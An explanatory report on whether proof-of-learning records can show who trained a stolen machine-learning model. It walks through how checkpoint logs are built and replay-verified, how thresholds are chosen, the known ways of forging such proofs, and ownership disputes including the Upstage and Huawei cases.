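# Whether Proofs of Training Can Certify Who Trained a Stolen Model, and What the Thief May Be Assumed to Know

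## Model theft, ownership disputes and training records

A proof of training is evidence that a particular party trained a machine-learning model. It usually consists of files that the party saved during training. One of its main proposed uses is to settle disputes over who made a model.

Suppose two companies come before a court with identical files, each several hundred gigabytes, containing a language model. Each company says it trained the model and the other stole it. Testing the model will not settle the dispute, because a perfect copy gives the same answers as the original. However, the real trainer spent months of computation producing the model, which the thief copied in an afternoon. If the real trainer kept records of that work, the court can ask to see them, but the thief may present records too.

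*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its present technical form. Jia and colleagues pointed out that a developer whose finished model had leaked had no way to show that the model came from its own training run, and they proposed a method for doing so. Their scheme, called proof-of-learning (PoL), is one of several kinds of proof of training.

### What a training run leaves behind

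A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its architecture specifies how many layers it has, how large they are and what each one computes. Its weights are the numbers used in those computations, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has both has the whole model and can run it, alter it or sell access to it.

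Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts from random values and corrects them over and over by a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer draws a small random group of training examples, a batch, and measures how wrong the model's answers are. That measure is the loss. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply, and moves each weight a little the other way. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, step $i$ is

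$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla_{W_{i-1}} \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}, \qquad \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_b} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the weights before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The second formula is the average loss over the $m$ examples in the batch $D_b$, where $f_{W_{i-1}}(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$ and $y$ is the correct output.

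A model with a single weight $w$ illustrates the arithmetic. The model multiplies its input by $w$, which starts at 1, and the batch is one example with input 2 and correct output 6. The model outputs 2. With the squared error $(2w - 6)^2$ as the loss, the gradient is $4(2w - 6) = -16$. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, and the model then outputs 3.6, which is closer to 6.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A dataset of 50,000 images in batches of 100 gives 500 steps per epoch, and a run of 200 epochs takes 100,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the run forms a chain from the initial weights $W_0$ to the final weights $W_T$.

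Training starts from randomly drawn weights and shuffles the examples into random batches. In practice, these draws come from a generator that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same draws. A developer who keeps the seed, the data and the code can repeat a run almost exactly, though graphics processors and similar chips add small numerical differences. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes these differences in its definitions, where each saved state of a model equals the previous one plus the update that the training algorithm computes and a noise term of limited size. Anyone who checks a record by re-running a stretch of training therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a thief can try to forge a record whose errors stay within that tolerance.

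Developers commonly save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the sequence of checkpoints from the initial model to the final one is the training trajectory. Chang and colleagues define a full training record as the method of setting the initial weights, the training algorithms with all their settings, the trajectory, and the data used between one checkpoint and the next.

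Hash functions and digital signatures help to show whether such a record has been changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint today, reveal the checkpoint years later, and let anyone confirm that it is the same file. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, because it fixes the data without revealing them. A signer produces a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

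A hash with a reliable date shows that somebody had the file by then, and a signature shows that the holder of a certain key endorsed it. Neither proves who trained the model, because hashing and signing require no training, and a thief can do both to stolen weights as easily as the company that made them.

### Ways of stealing a model

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its weights. An intruder who downloads the file has exactly the same numbers as the developer, as with the two companies in court. Confirmed thefts of secret weights are hard to find in the public record. In the closest recent disputes, developers had already put their weights online, and rivals were accused of reusing them and passing the result off as their own.

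In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI made that charge against Huawei. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost that the group had compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of their attention parameters, the weights that govern how a language model relates the words in a text to one another. The group also pointed to a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had not built the model by further training someone else's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The correlation was a reason to investigate, but it did not establish a theft.

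Insiders can also steal AI technology. In August 2026 a US federal judge acquitted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of espionage but let his conviction for stealing AI trade secrets stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Elon Musk's company xAI alleges in a complaint that a former researcher copied trade secrets to his own devices and resigned three days later to join OpenAI (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*). According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, he allegedly took xAI's entire source code base.

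Neither case was about two parties claiming the same weights, but both are relevant to proofs of training. An employee with access to the code may also be able to take the logs, seeds and checkpoints, which record the model's real training history. An outsider who steals only the finished model would have to invent that history. Beck Reed Riden also note that it is hard to show that stolen code contributed to a rival's model without access to the rival's training data, weights and development history. Courts may therefore want training records even when nobody has offered a formal proof.

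A thief can also copy a model without access to its weights. Jia and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the attacker gathers inputs, sends them to the victim's model and trains a new model, called a surrogate, on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely use it for legitimate purposes, often on their own models. It draws accusations when a company uses it on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

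In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They say, for example, that Moonshot AI used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. Some of the victims had already published figures. Lawfare reports Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries. TechRadar notes that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations of this kind by American officials. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the American companies themselves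 face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their training data.

Imitation is an awkward case for a proof of training because the company that makes a surrogate really does train it and can keep an honest record of doing so. The agencies complain that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it took from others. A record of the computation would leave that out too, unless the verifier asked where the data came from.

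### Evidence in the model and evidence of the run

Older ways of showing ownership rely on something in the model itself, such as a watermark that the owner adds deliberately. In the common version, which Asokan describes in *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, the owner picks some unusual inputs, gives them deliberately wrong labels and trains on them alongside the ordinary data, so that the model memorises the errors. The owner also obtains a dated commitment to the model and the marked inputs. Later, a judge feeds those inputs to a suspect model and, if it makes the same mistakes, concludes that it is a copy. This kind of watermark does not survive when a thief trains a surrogate model, and watermarks in general tend to be removable and to reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. They also make false accusations possible. Asokan and co-workers showed that an accuser can craft inputs that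 many independently trained models get wrong in the same way, register them as a watermark, and use them to make an innocent developer's model appear stolen. The judge could generate the marked inputs or check how the accuser made them, but Asokan considers the first a bottleneck and the second expensive.

To fingerprint a model, the owner plants nothing and looks for features the model already has that a copy would inherit but an independently trained model would not. Some methods search for inputs that fool the model and its copies but not other models. Another, dataset inference, tests whether the suspect model learned from the owner's training data, though Asokan warns that under some conditions it flags innocent models or misses stolen ones. The comparison of attention parameters in the Huawei affair was also a fingerprint. Fingerprints work well when a suspect denies any connection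 with the owner's model. They are of little help to the court with two identical files, because both companies already agree that the files match, and the match does not show who copied whom.

A dispute in South Korea involved both a model fingerprint and a training record. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B, which Upstage had built for a government programme, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence, KoreaTechDesk reported, was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing the next day. He argued that such parameters look alike in most language models and, according to Digital Today, that they made up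 only about 0.0004% of this one. He also showed training logs and checkpoints, a record he called a "parenting diary." The loss started high and fell gradually, as it does when a model begins from random weights.

Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko apologised and the affair was over within three days. The training record clearly helped to settle it. The science ministry's own test of originality also relied on the history of the run, requiring random initial weights and training that can be traced from start to finish. Still, the case was easier than the one before the imaginary court, because nobody else claimed to have trained Solar Open's weights and so there was no competing record. Loss curves on a screen are also weak evidence against a determined liar, who can draw a falling curve without training anything. The ministry planned its own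 further round of verification.

A proof of training turns this sort of diary into a record that an expert can check. A thief who takes a finished model has no genuine record of its training, whereas the trainer could save one during the run, so a party that produces a valid record is probably the trainer. In PoL the expert tests the record by re-running parts of the training. Jia and colleagues stress that the trainer only has to keep additional logs, and need not change the model or the training algorithm as a watermark requires. The argument's weak point is that it needs false records to be either detectable or so expensive to produce that theft is no longer worthwhile. Chang and colleagues see that expense as the great attraction of the approach, because forging a record might cost even more than honest training. They also observe that attackers quickly broke schemes that their designers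 had thought secure.

The technical literature describes three parties. The prover claims to have trained the model and submits a training record as evidence. The verifier, whom researchers assume to be honest and competent, checks the record. Chang and colleagues suggest that a court or a patent office could be the verifier. The thief holds a stolen model and tries to get a forged record accepted. In an actual hearing, the verifier sees two provers with two records and does not know which prover is lying.

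Whether a proof of training can certify who trained a stolen model depends on what an accepted proof establishes and which thieves it can withstand. The proof might show that somebody carried out a certain computation without showing that the party now holding the record did so, or did so before anyone else. Asokan complains that research on machine-learning security is often careless about defining the attacker, and asks authors to state what the attacker can see of the model and its training data, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Each of these assumptions can change whether a scheme works. A scheme may hold against a thief who has only the final weights but fail against one who also has the training data, or who knows in advance which steps of the run the verifier will check.

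## How a checkpoint-based proof is made and checked

To check a PoL, the verifier loads one checkpoint from the prover's log, repeats the training that should lead to the next checkpoint, and measures how far the result is from the logged checkpoint. Chang and colleagues call such schemes retraining-based, as opposed to schemes that only look for statistical patterns in the trajectory.

Jia and colleagues tried the method on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images. Both models trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, which comes to 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 steps in all.

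### Making the proof

The proof has four parts, which Jia and colleagues write as $\mathcal{P} = (\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$. $\mathbb{W}$ holds the saved weights. $\mathbb{I}$ lists the training examples in each batch by their position in the dataset. $\mathbb{H}$ holds signatures of those examples, which in practice are hashes. $\mathbb{A}$ holds the settings, such as the architecture, the loss function, the learning rate and the optimizer (the variant of gradient descent in use).

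The prover builds this log during training. It draws the initial weights and records how it drew them. At the start of each epoch, it divides the data into random batches. At every step, it updates the weights and logs the batch's indices, the batch's hash and the current settings. The weights take up far more room than these entries, so the prover saves them only at every $k$-th step, where $k$ is the checkpoint interval, and leaves a blank at the others. When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it. The prover can also have the log timestamped, in case someone else later claims to have had it first.

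The hashes commit a prover to its training data while letting it keep that data private until a dispute arises. Without them, a dishonest prover could publish invented checkpoints and later look for data that seems to lead from one to the next. The code that Jia and colleagues released makes a single hash of all the training images but leaves out their labels, so a prover could change the labels later without changing the hash. A court would need a version that covers the labels too.

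A verifier needs more than the weights and data to repeat a stretch of training. Many optimizers use momentum, so each update also depends on a decaying sum of earlier gradients, and a verifier who restarts without that sum gets different weights. The released code therefore saves the optimizer's state in every checkpoint. Training programs also crop and flip images at random to add variety. *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues) includes such sources of randomness among the things a log should record. The released code does not record them, so its verifier replays the right images with different crops, which adds to the mismatch. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts PoL to the checking of scientific results, and its log does save the state of these random alterations.

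### Testing the initial weights

A thief could train a stolen model for another hundred steps and keep an honest log of them. Every checkpoint in the log would pass a replay, and the thief could claim that the starting weights were random and good only by luck. The verifier therefore examines the initial weights $W_0$ before replaying any steps.

Developers usually draw initial weights from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, whose width depends on the size of the layer. The prover has to name its method, and Jia and colleagues require it to come from a list of publicly known ones, since otherwise a thief could make up a method to fit the stolen weights. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical check of whether a set of numbers could have come from a given distribution, to each layer in turn. The test uses the quantity

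$$D = \max_x \left| F_n(x) - F(x) \right|$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the share of the layer's $n$ weights that are no larger than $x$, and $F(x)$ is the share that the distribution predicts. If the method draws weights evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, three quarters of them should lie below 0.05. If 78% do, the gap at that point is three percentage points.

Random draws always leave some gap, so the test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability that a genuine draw would show a gap at least that large. Jia and colleagues reject the proof if the p-value of any layer falls below 0.01. The gap needed for rejection is about 1.6 percentage points in a layer of 10,000 weights and about 16 points in a layer of 100. Neural networks have many large layers, which makes the test sensitive to small shifts.

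Trained weights fail the check for a random start almost immediately. ResNet-20 failed after 7 updates on average, and ResNet-50 after one. At that stage, ResNet-20 classified 10.5% of images correctly and ResNet-50 1.1%, barely better than the 10% and 1% expected from guessing. Because the check detects even this little training, a thief cannot pass off finished weights as a random start.

However, the cut-off of 0.01 would fail many honest provers. ResNet-20 has about 20 layers, and a genuine random draw has a 1% chance of failing in each, so the chance that at least one layer fails is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. Jia and colleagues mention it only for layers whose initial weights were not drawn independently, but independent layers also need it. Another limit is that the test checks only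 whether the values in each layer are distributed like a random draw, which a thief can make too.

Many honest developers start from a model that someone has already trained rather than from random weights, so their $W_0$ would fail the test. For these cases Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust, in which the prover also submits a PoL for the starting model, another for that model's predecessor if it had one, and so on back to a random start. Every proof in the chain must pass. If each of five proofs independently has a 95% chance of passing, an honest prover gets the whole chain accepted only 77% of the time. A developer who builds on a published model whose makers kept no log cannot complete the chain.

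### Replaying the largest updates

Once the initial weights have passed, the verifier measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. Within every epoch it ranks these updates by size and picks the $Q$ largest, where $Q$ is the checking budget. For each one it does the following:

1. It obtains the training examples that the log lists for the interval and compares them with the recorded hashes.
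2. It loads the checkpoint $W_t$ at the start of the interval.
3. It runs $k$ training steps with the recorded batches and settings, and arrives at weights $W'_{t+k}$.
4. It measures the distance from $W'_{t+k}$ to the recorded checkpoint $W_{t+k}$, and rejects the whole proof if that distance exceeds the threshold $\delta$.

The model with a single weight began at 1 and moved to 1.8 in its first step. Three more steps on the same example take it to 2.28, 2.568 and 2.741. With $k = 2$, an honest log contains the weights 1, 2.28 and 2.741. The update from 1 to 2.28 is the larger, so a verifier with $Q = 1$ loads the weight 1, runs two steps and gets 2.28, as recorded. A thief who has stolen only the final weight, 2.741, might submit the sequence 1, 2, 2.741, with a made-up middle value. The larger update is then the one from 1 to 2. The verifier's replay again ends at 2.28, which differs from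 the recorded 2 by 0.28, so the proof fails.

The verifier starts each replay from a recorded checkpoint, rather than from the end of its previous replay, to keep numerical differences from building up. Jia and colleagues found that a replay of all 78,000 steps without restarting ended nearly as far from the original model as an unrelated model would be.

The verifier checks the largest updates because honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, since big ones overshoot. A forged record usually has to get from a random start to the stolen weights, and a shortcut between them appears as an unusually large update. Jia and colleagues tested this by training a fresh network for some number of steps, then switching to the "stolen" weights and training those for one more epoch. The switch was the only false step. It was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models and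 far longer than any honest update, so replaying the largest update in each epoch ($k = 1$) was enough to catch it. Replaying 200 steps chosen at random would have taken the same effort but found the switch with a probability of only 1 in 390.

In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) recommend checking only the one or two largest updates per epoch, which they say was enough against the forgeries they had considered. This rule is predictable. A thief who knows $Q$, the number of updates checked per epoch, can make the largest updates genuine so that the forged ones go unchecked. Nguyen and colleagues instead choose at random which intervals to check.

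A verifier who checks only some intervals assumes that a false record will have at least one bad interval among them. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) call this assumption representativeness in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They doubt that checking the largest updates satisfies it, since the size of one update is little evidence of whether the others are valid. Their doubt carries more weight because several of them had also worked on the original scheme.

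### Choosing the threshold

The mismatch between an honest prover's checkpoint and the verifier's replay is the reproduction error, $\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) = d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k})$, where $d$ is some measure of distance between two sets of weights. Jia and colleagues require that

$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

The reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the average distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture, dataset and method of drawing initial weights, but with different random draws.

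The lower limit protects honest provers. The verifier rejects the whole proof if any interval fails, so the threshold must exceed the largest error an honest prover produces, not just the average. In the 200-epoch run with $Q = 1$, the verifier checks 200 intervals. If each honest interval had a 99.9% chance of passing, independently of the others, the proof would pass only about 82% of the time.

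The threshold $\delta$ must be below $d_{\text{ref}}$ because otherwise the verifier could replay an interval, get weights no closer to the recorded checkpoint than an unrelated model's, and still accept. In practice $\delta$ has to be far below $d_{\text{ref}}$, because a thief can use any slack in the threshold to pass off false checkpoints.

For ResNet-20, Jia and colleagues measured a $d_{\text{ref}}$ of 71.4 using the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Spread over 270,000 weights, this is a typical difference of about 0.14 per weight. In their plain-language account, they say that they set $\delta$ two orders of magnitude below the distance between independent models, which would make $\delta$ about 0.7 here. Their released code uses a default of 10, or 14% of $d_{\text{ref}}$, for checkpoints 100 steps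 apart. The code can also compare weights by the sum of the absolute differences, by the largest single difference or by the angle between the two sets. Its default thresholds for those measures are between about 1% and 4% of the corresponding reference distances, so a verifier's strictness depends a good deal on which measure it uses.

The verifier also has to raise $\delta$ as the checkpoint interval $k$ grows, because numerical differences have more time to build up. A thief who could choose a long interval would get a looser check, which is why Fang and colleagues insist that the verifier set $k$. In an ownership dispute, however, the trainer saves its checkpoints months or years before anyone appoints an expert to examine them, and cannot go back to save more. Somebody would have to settle the longest acceptable interval in advance. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could fix $\delta$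 and $Q$, and it would have to fix $k$ too.

As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting the threshold $\delta$ to the average size of a few training updates. Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier train a model under the same settings as the prover, replay parts of that run, and set $\delta$ to ten times the largest error it finds. They divide each error by the distance the weights travelled during the interval, so an error of 1 means that the replay missed by as much as the weights had moved. For a small image classifier, the thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the graphics processor did not reproduce its own results exactly. A threshold of 0.84 tolerates large errors. In one of their tests, an interval of 50 steps passed although the prover had computed only the first 35.

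There may be no good value for the threshold. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, there is a smallest threshold that accepts a chosen share of honest steps, and a largest one that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the second is smaller than the first, the verifier must either reject too many honest steps or accept too many forgeries. The proof does not give the two values for a particular model. Calculating them would require a good description of the noise in training, which varies with the hardware and software, and nobody has one.

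### What the prover stores and the verifier replays

A run of $E$ epochs with $S$ steps each produces $ES/k$ checkpoints, and the verifier replays $EQk$ steps. The table applies these formulas to the ResNet-20 run. Its figures are calculations, not measurements by Jia and colleagues. They assume that each checkpoint stores 270,000 weights of 4 bytes each, or 1.08 megabytes.

| Checkpoint interval $k$ | Budget $Q$ | Steps replayed | Share of the 78,000 steps | Checkpoints saved | Storage |
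|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.3% | 78,000 | 84 GB |
| 12 | 1 | 2,400 | 3% | 6,500 | 7.0 GB |
| 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 26% | 780 | 0.84 GB |
| 100 | 3 | 60,000 | 77% | 780 | 0.84 GB |
| 390 | 1 | 78,000 | 100% | 200 | 0.22 GB |

With an interval of 100 steps and a budget of 1, for instance, the verifier replays 100 steps in each of 200 epochs, or 20,000 in all. Raising the budget to 3 increases the total to 60,000. An epoch of 390 steps contains only about four intervals, so with a budget of 3 the verifier replays most of the run and the ranking by size hardly matters.

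For a fixed $Q$, halving the verifier's work doubles the prover's storage. This is because the share of steps replayed, $Qk/S$, times the number of checkpoints, $ES/k$, is $QE$, which does not depend on $k$. A PoL need not take any additional storage, as Jia and colleagues point out, because developers commonly save one checkpoint per epoch anyway and the reproduction error at that interval is still well below $d_{\text{ref}}$. But a verifier who receives one checkpoint per epoch has to replay every step of the run, as the last row shows.

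The storage figures are low because they count only the weights. The optimizer in the released code also keeps one momentum value for every weight, which roughly doubles the size of a checkpoint. Saving the weights at half precision, as Jia and colleagues suggest, would halve their size. Replacing old checkpoints with hashes would save far more, but a hash can only confirm an exact match, and the verifier's replay never matches exactly. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the prover commit to each epoch's checkpoints with a hash, wait for a random draw of the intervals to be checked, and then delete the checkpoints not needed for those intervals. In their experiments, this would have cut storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of the space needed to keep every checkpoint.

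The prover can still have to hand over nearly all of its data when the verifier replays only a few of the training steps. Jia and colleagues give the expected fraction of the dataset that the verifier needs as $1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E$. At $k = 12$ and $Q = 1$, the verifier replays 3% of the steps, but over 200 epochs those steps use 99.8% of the images.

These figures are for a tiny model. If the language model in the imaginary court case takes up 300 gigabytes, 780 checkpoints would take up 234 terabytes, not counting optimizer state. The verification budget would also need rethinking. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so a verifier who checks one interval per epoch would check only one interval in the entire run.

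### The two cost requirements

Jia and colleagues sum up what a PoL has to achieve in two inequalities. $C_T$ is the cost of training the model honestly, $C_V$ the cost of verifying the proof, and $C_A$ the cost to a thief of producing a forged proof that passes. Costs vary from run to run, so the inequalities compare their expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T], \qquad \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

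The first requirement is that checking take no more computation than training. The replays in the table meet it, though the last one only just does. But the table omits the computation needed to find a threshold. To measure $d_{\text{ref}}$ for a disputed model, the verifier must train at least one more model of the same kind to completion, which takes as much computation as the original training. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem. Replaying the chosen intervals of a submission took them less than 1.5 seconds, yet verification as a whole took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the verifier's own reference run. Their models had at most about 500,000 weights, and a run took seconds. No court could pay for a second training run of a large language model. It would have to use a threshold from smaller or similar models, or a rule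 of thumb, without knowing how well either suits the model in dispute.

Under the second inequality, forging a proof must take at least as much computation as honest training. This must hold for every method of forgery, including records that pass the checks but describe no possible training run. Jia and colleagues supported the inequality with experiments on particular forgeries and a conjecture that running training backwards never takes less computation than running it forwards, but they did not prove the inequality. Even if it holds, a thief who uses as much computation as the trainer did could get a forged proof accepted without violating it.

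## What an accepted proof shows about who trained a model

A verifier who accepts a PoL has found that the initial weights look random and that repeating some stretches of the recorded training run gives nearly the recorded weights. A court needs several further assumptions to conclude from this whose model it is, and a thief can take advantage if any of them fails.

### Four meanings of provenance

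When people ask about a model's provenance, they may have any of four claims in mind:

- Validity: the training record describes a run that leads to the disputed weights.
- Effort: the prover carried out the computation.
- Precedence: the prover had the model or its training record before the other party did.
- Derivation: somebody made a suspect model out of the prover's model, by copying it, training it further or imitating it.

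Replaying training steps tests whether a training record is valid. If forging a record takes a lot of computation, a successful replay also supports the claim that the prover put in the effort of training. It doesn't show when the training happened. Because it covers only one model, it also can't show that another model was derived from that one.

Watermarks and fingerprints test whether one model was derived from another. *LiteGuard* (2026) describes a typical fingerprint test. The owner prepares a set of test inputs and pairs each with a small trained checker. The judge runs the suspect model on the inputs, and each checker scores the model's output from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to come from a pirated copy. If the average score exceeds a threshold, the judge concludes that the model is a copy. The test uses no training record. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protections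 for images and the models that handle them, reports that ownership disputes over such models have moved from copies of whole models to services built on them and components reused from them. In these disputes, the court has to decide whether the service or component was derived from the owner's model.

### From an accepted record to ownership

According to Chang and colleagues, proofs of training rest on the rule that a party with a valid training record for a model counts as its owner. For PoL, the full argument has six steps.

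1. The record passes the verifier's checks. This is the only step that the verifier observes.
2. Only the record of a real training run can pass. This supports validity.
3. Making a record that passes takes at least as much computation as training the model. This supports effort, though it does not say whose.
4. The party that submits the record also made it. This makes the effort the prover's own, and it depends on evidence of precedence.
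5. The run did not build on another party's model. This rules out derivation.
6. Whoever trains a model owns it. This is a rule of law or contract, and none of the four claims supports it.

If false records can pass but take as much computing to produce as training does, an accepted proof still shows that somebody did a great deal of computing, though perhaps only to forge the proof. It is weaker evidence than it seems that the prover did that computing, because a replay gives the same result whoever hands over the files.

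The last step, inferring that the prover owns the model, often fails. Jia and colleagues designed PoL for ownership disputes, but also for a developer who spreads training over other people's computers and wants proof that each of them did its share. Such a worker has a valid record, did the computation and had the resulting weights before anyone else, but the developer owns the model. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that existing schemes treat the prover as the owner, which is wrong when a company pays a contractor to train a model or sells a model it has trained. To decide who owns the model in such cases, a court would need to see the contract as well as the checkpoints.

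### Kinds of forged proof

A forged proof is a proof for a stolen model that passes verification. Jia and colleagues call it a "dishonest spoof" if the expected computation needed to make it is less than that of honest training, or $\mathbb{E}[C_A] < \mathbb{E}[C_T]$ in the notation of the cost requirements. Otherwise they call it an "honest spoof", because a thief who does as much computation as honest training requires has saved none by stealing. The second label is misleading in court, where an honest spoof is still a false claim to somebody else's model.

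They also sort forgeries by the kind of record the thief ends up with:

- In retraining-based spoofing, the thief recreates the trainer's own record exactly.
- In stochastic spoofing, the thief finds a different record that is valid and leads to the stolen weights.
- In structurally correct spoofing, the record has the right form and passes the checks, but its steps do not really produce its checkpoints.
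- In distillation-based spoofing, the thief makes a valid record for a modified model that performs as well as the stolen one.

Structurally correct spoofing produces an invalid record, but stochastic spoofing produces a valid one, so even a valid record may not be a model's history. Many sequences of training steps can lead to the same weights, so two parties could in principle both hold valid records for one model, although only one of those runs produced it.

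Jia and colleagues argue that a thief can't exactly recreate the trainer's record because the chips add a small random error at every step. The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the chance of following one particular path through thousands of steps is practically zero. Against stochastic spoofing, they argue that a thief working backwards from the final weights has to compute at least one gradient for every step undone, which is as much work as the step itself. This second argument covers only forgeries that retrace a run step by step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that three of them, working with others, have since forged proofs with less computation than training requires.

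### Copies and fine-tuned copies

PoL is best suited to exact copies. Only the trainer has a record that ends in the disputed weights, so the court can decide for the trainer if the thief has no practical way to forge one.

The thief can also change the weights slightly before using them. Liu and colleagues object that PoL helps only if the two models are identical, since the trainer's record leads to the original weights and not to the altered ones. They are right about the proof itself, but the trainer can also point to how close the two models' weights are. Two independently trained copies of ResNet-20 lie about 71 units apart, so a suspect model one unit from the trainer's final checkpoint almost certainly came from it. This comparison is a fingerprint rather than a proof of training, and the court has to obtain the suspect model's weights to make it. The thief can also reorder the neurons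 in each layer along with their connections, which moves the weights a long way without changing what the model does. The court's expert would have to undo the reordering before measuring the distance.

If a thief trains the stolen model a little further and logs the extra steps, the record of those steps is valid and the thief did the work, though there was little of it. If the thief claims that the stolen weights were just a lucky initialization, the test of initial weights detects the lie. A thief who instead admits that the weights came from an earlier model must, under the chain of trust, produce a proof for that model too.

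The acceptance rates in a chain multiply, so ten honest proofs that each pass 99% of the time will all pass only about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$). Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the use of very long chains. To reduce the work, they have the verifier keep a list of accepted proofs, so that it can look up a popular starting model instead of checking it again. If a forged proof got onto the list, the verifier would not recheck it, and every model built on that starting point would have a false training history.

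The chain shows which model a developer started from, but not whether the developer had permission to use it. A thief who submits the trainer's own published proof for the starting model has in effect admitted that their model derives from the trainer's, and the remaining dispute is whether the licence allowed this.

### Surrogates

The maker of a surrogate can have an honest proof of training, with a valid record, real effort and initial weights that pass their test. The surrogate still derives from the victim's model, because its training labels are that model's answers.

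Jia and colleagues concede that a PoL cannot connect a model to its surrogate or prevent anyone from making one. But they think it can still help the original developer in a dispute. If the surrogate's maker falsely accuses the developer of theft, the developer can respond with a record that has an earlier date. The PoL does not help the developer accuse the surrogate's maker of theft.

The concession seems to conflict with their requirement that every forgery on their list, including distillation-based spoofing, take at least as much computation as training. A surrogate that performs as well as the original but took less computation to train would violate this requirement, and the verifier's checks could not detect it.

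Other methods do try to detect imitation. Liu and colleagues describe DAWN, a watermark in which the victim's service deliberately gives wrong answers to a small fraction of each customer's queries, so that a surrogate trained on the answers learns the same errors. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a test for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models reconstruct the images they trained on more accurately than new ones. The owner checks whether the suspect model shows this difference across a whole set of images, since a low error on a single image proves little. Both methods rely on the suspect model's behaviour, which the suspect may be able to interfere with. *iSeal* (2025), a fingerprinting method for language models, assumes that the judge can only send queries to the suspect model, while the thief controls the weights and can alter the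 answers during the test.

### Retraining from scratch

A rival who has the trainer's data and code can also repeat the whole run, but this will not normally reproduce the disputed weights. When Jia and colleagues retrained ResNet-20 from the same initial weights with the same batches, and set the software to use only deterministic operations, the result was still 57% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The rival gets a new model with an honest proof of its own. If the trainer owned the data, they may have a complaint about that, but the rival did not steal the weights.

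Some derivation tests blur this distinction. Liu and colleagues note that dataset inference, the fingerprint that looks for traces of the owner's training data, counts any model trained on that data as stolen, even if its developer trained it independently. Two companies that trained on the same public dataset could each use the test to accuse the other.

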